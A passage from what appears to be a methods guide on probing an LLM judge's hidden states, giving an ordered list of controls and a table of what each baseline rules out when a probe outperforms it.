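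The TRAPSBench control is useful because the model gave the same kind of output for both classes. To apply it to a judge, researchers can take all the pairs where the judge chose the first answer and test whether the probe can tell the correct choices from the wrong ones. The margin still varies within this group, so a stricter version compares pairs with similar margins. A probe that succeeds there uses information that neither the verdict nor the margin contains.

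### An order for the controls

The cheapest controls come first, because they may explain the whole gap:

1. Check a sample of the reference labels by hand or by an exact rule.
2. Split the data by question or source, and put the test part aside.
3. Find the best decoded score on the training part, trying several prompts, both orders of the answers and the expected score or margin.
4. Fit a threshold for that score, using the same labels as the probe.
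5. Train classifiers on surface features and on the output of a separate text encoder.
6. Choose the probe's layer, position and penalty within the training part.
7. Repeat step 6 many times with shuffled labels.
8. Score every method once on the test part, using the same measure, and calculate the interval for each difference by resampling whole questions or sources.
9. Repeat the comparison among items with the same verdict and similar margins.
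10. Fine-tune the judge on the same labels, and plot each method's accuracy against the number of labels.
11. Test everything on new prompts and on a dataset where the main surface cue is absent or reversed.

Beating a baseline that fails for technical reasons shows nothing. The text encoder in step 5 should therefore at least beat a classifier that always gives the same answer, and the fine-tuning in step 10 needs reasonable settings.

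| Baseline | If the probe still does better |
|---|---|
| Best decoded score | A crude decoding rule or a poor prompt does not explain the gap. |
| Fitted threshold | The probe has information that the output score does not express, or makes better use of the labels. A higher AUC shows that it also ranks the items better. |
| Surface features | The probe reads more than the measured cues. Unmeasured cues remain possible. |
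| Text-only encoder | The judge's hidden states make something readable that this encoder does not. |
| Shuffled labels | Leakage, chance and the search for the best layer do not explain the result. |
| Equal-label fine-tuning | Reading the hidden states makes better use of these labels than this training recipe. The judgement may still come from the labels. |
| New distribution | The signal is not specific to one dataset. If the main cue is reversed there, the probe does not depend on that cue. |
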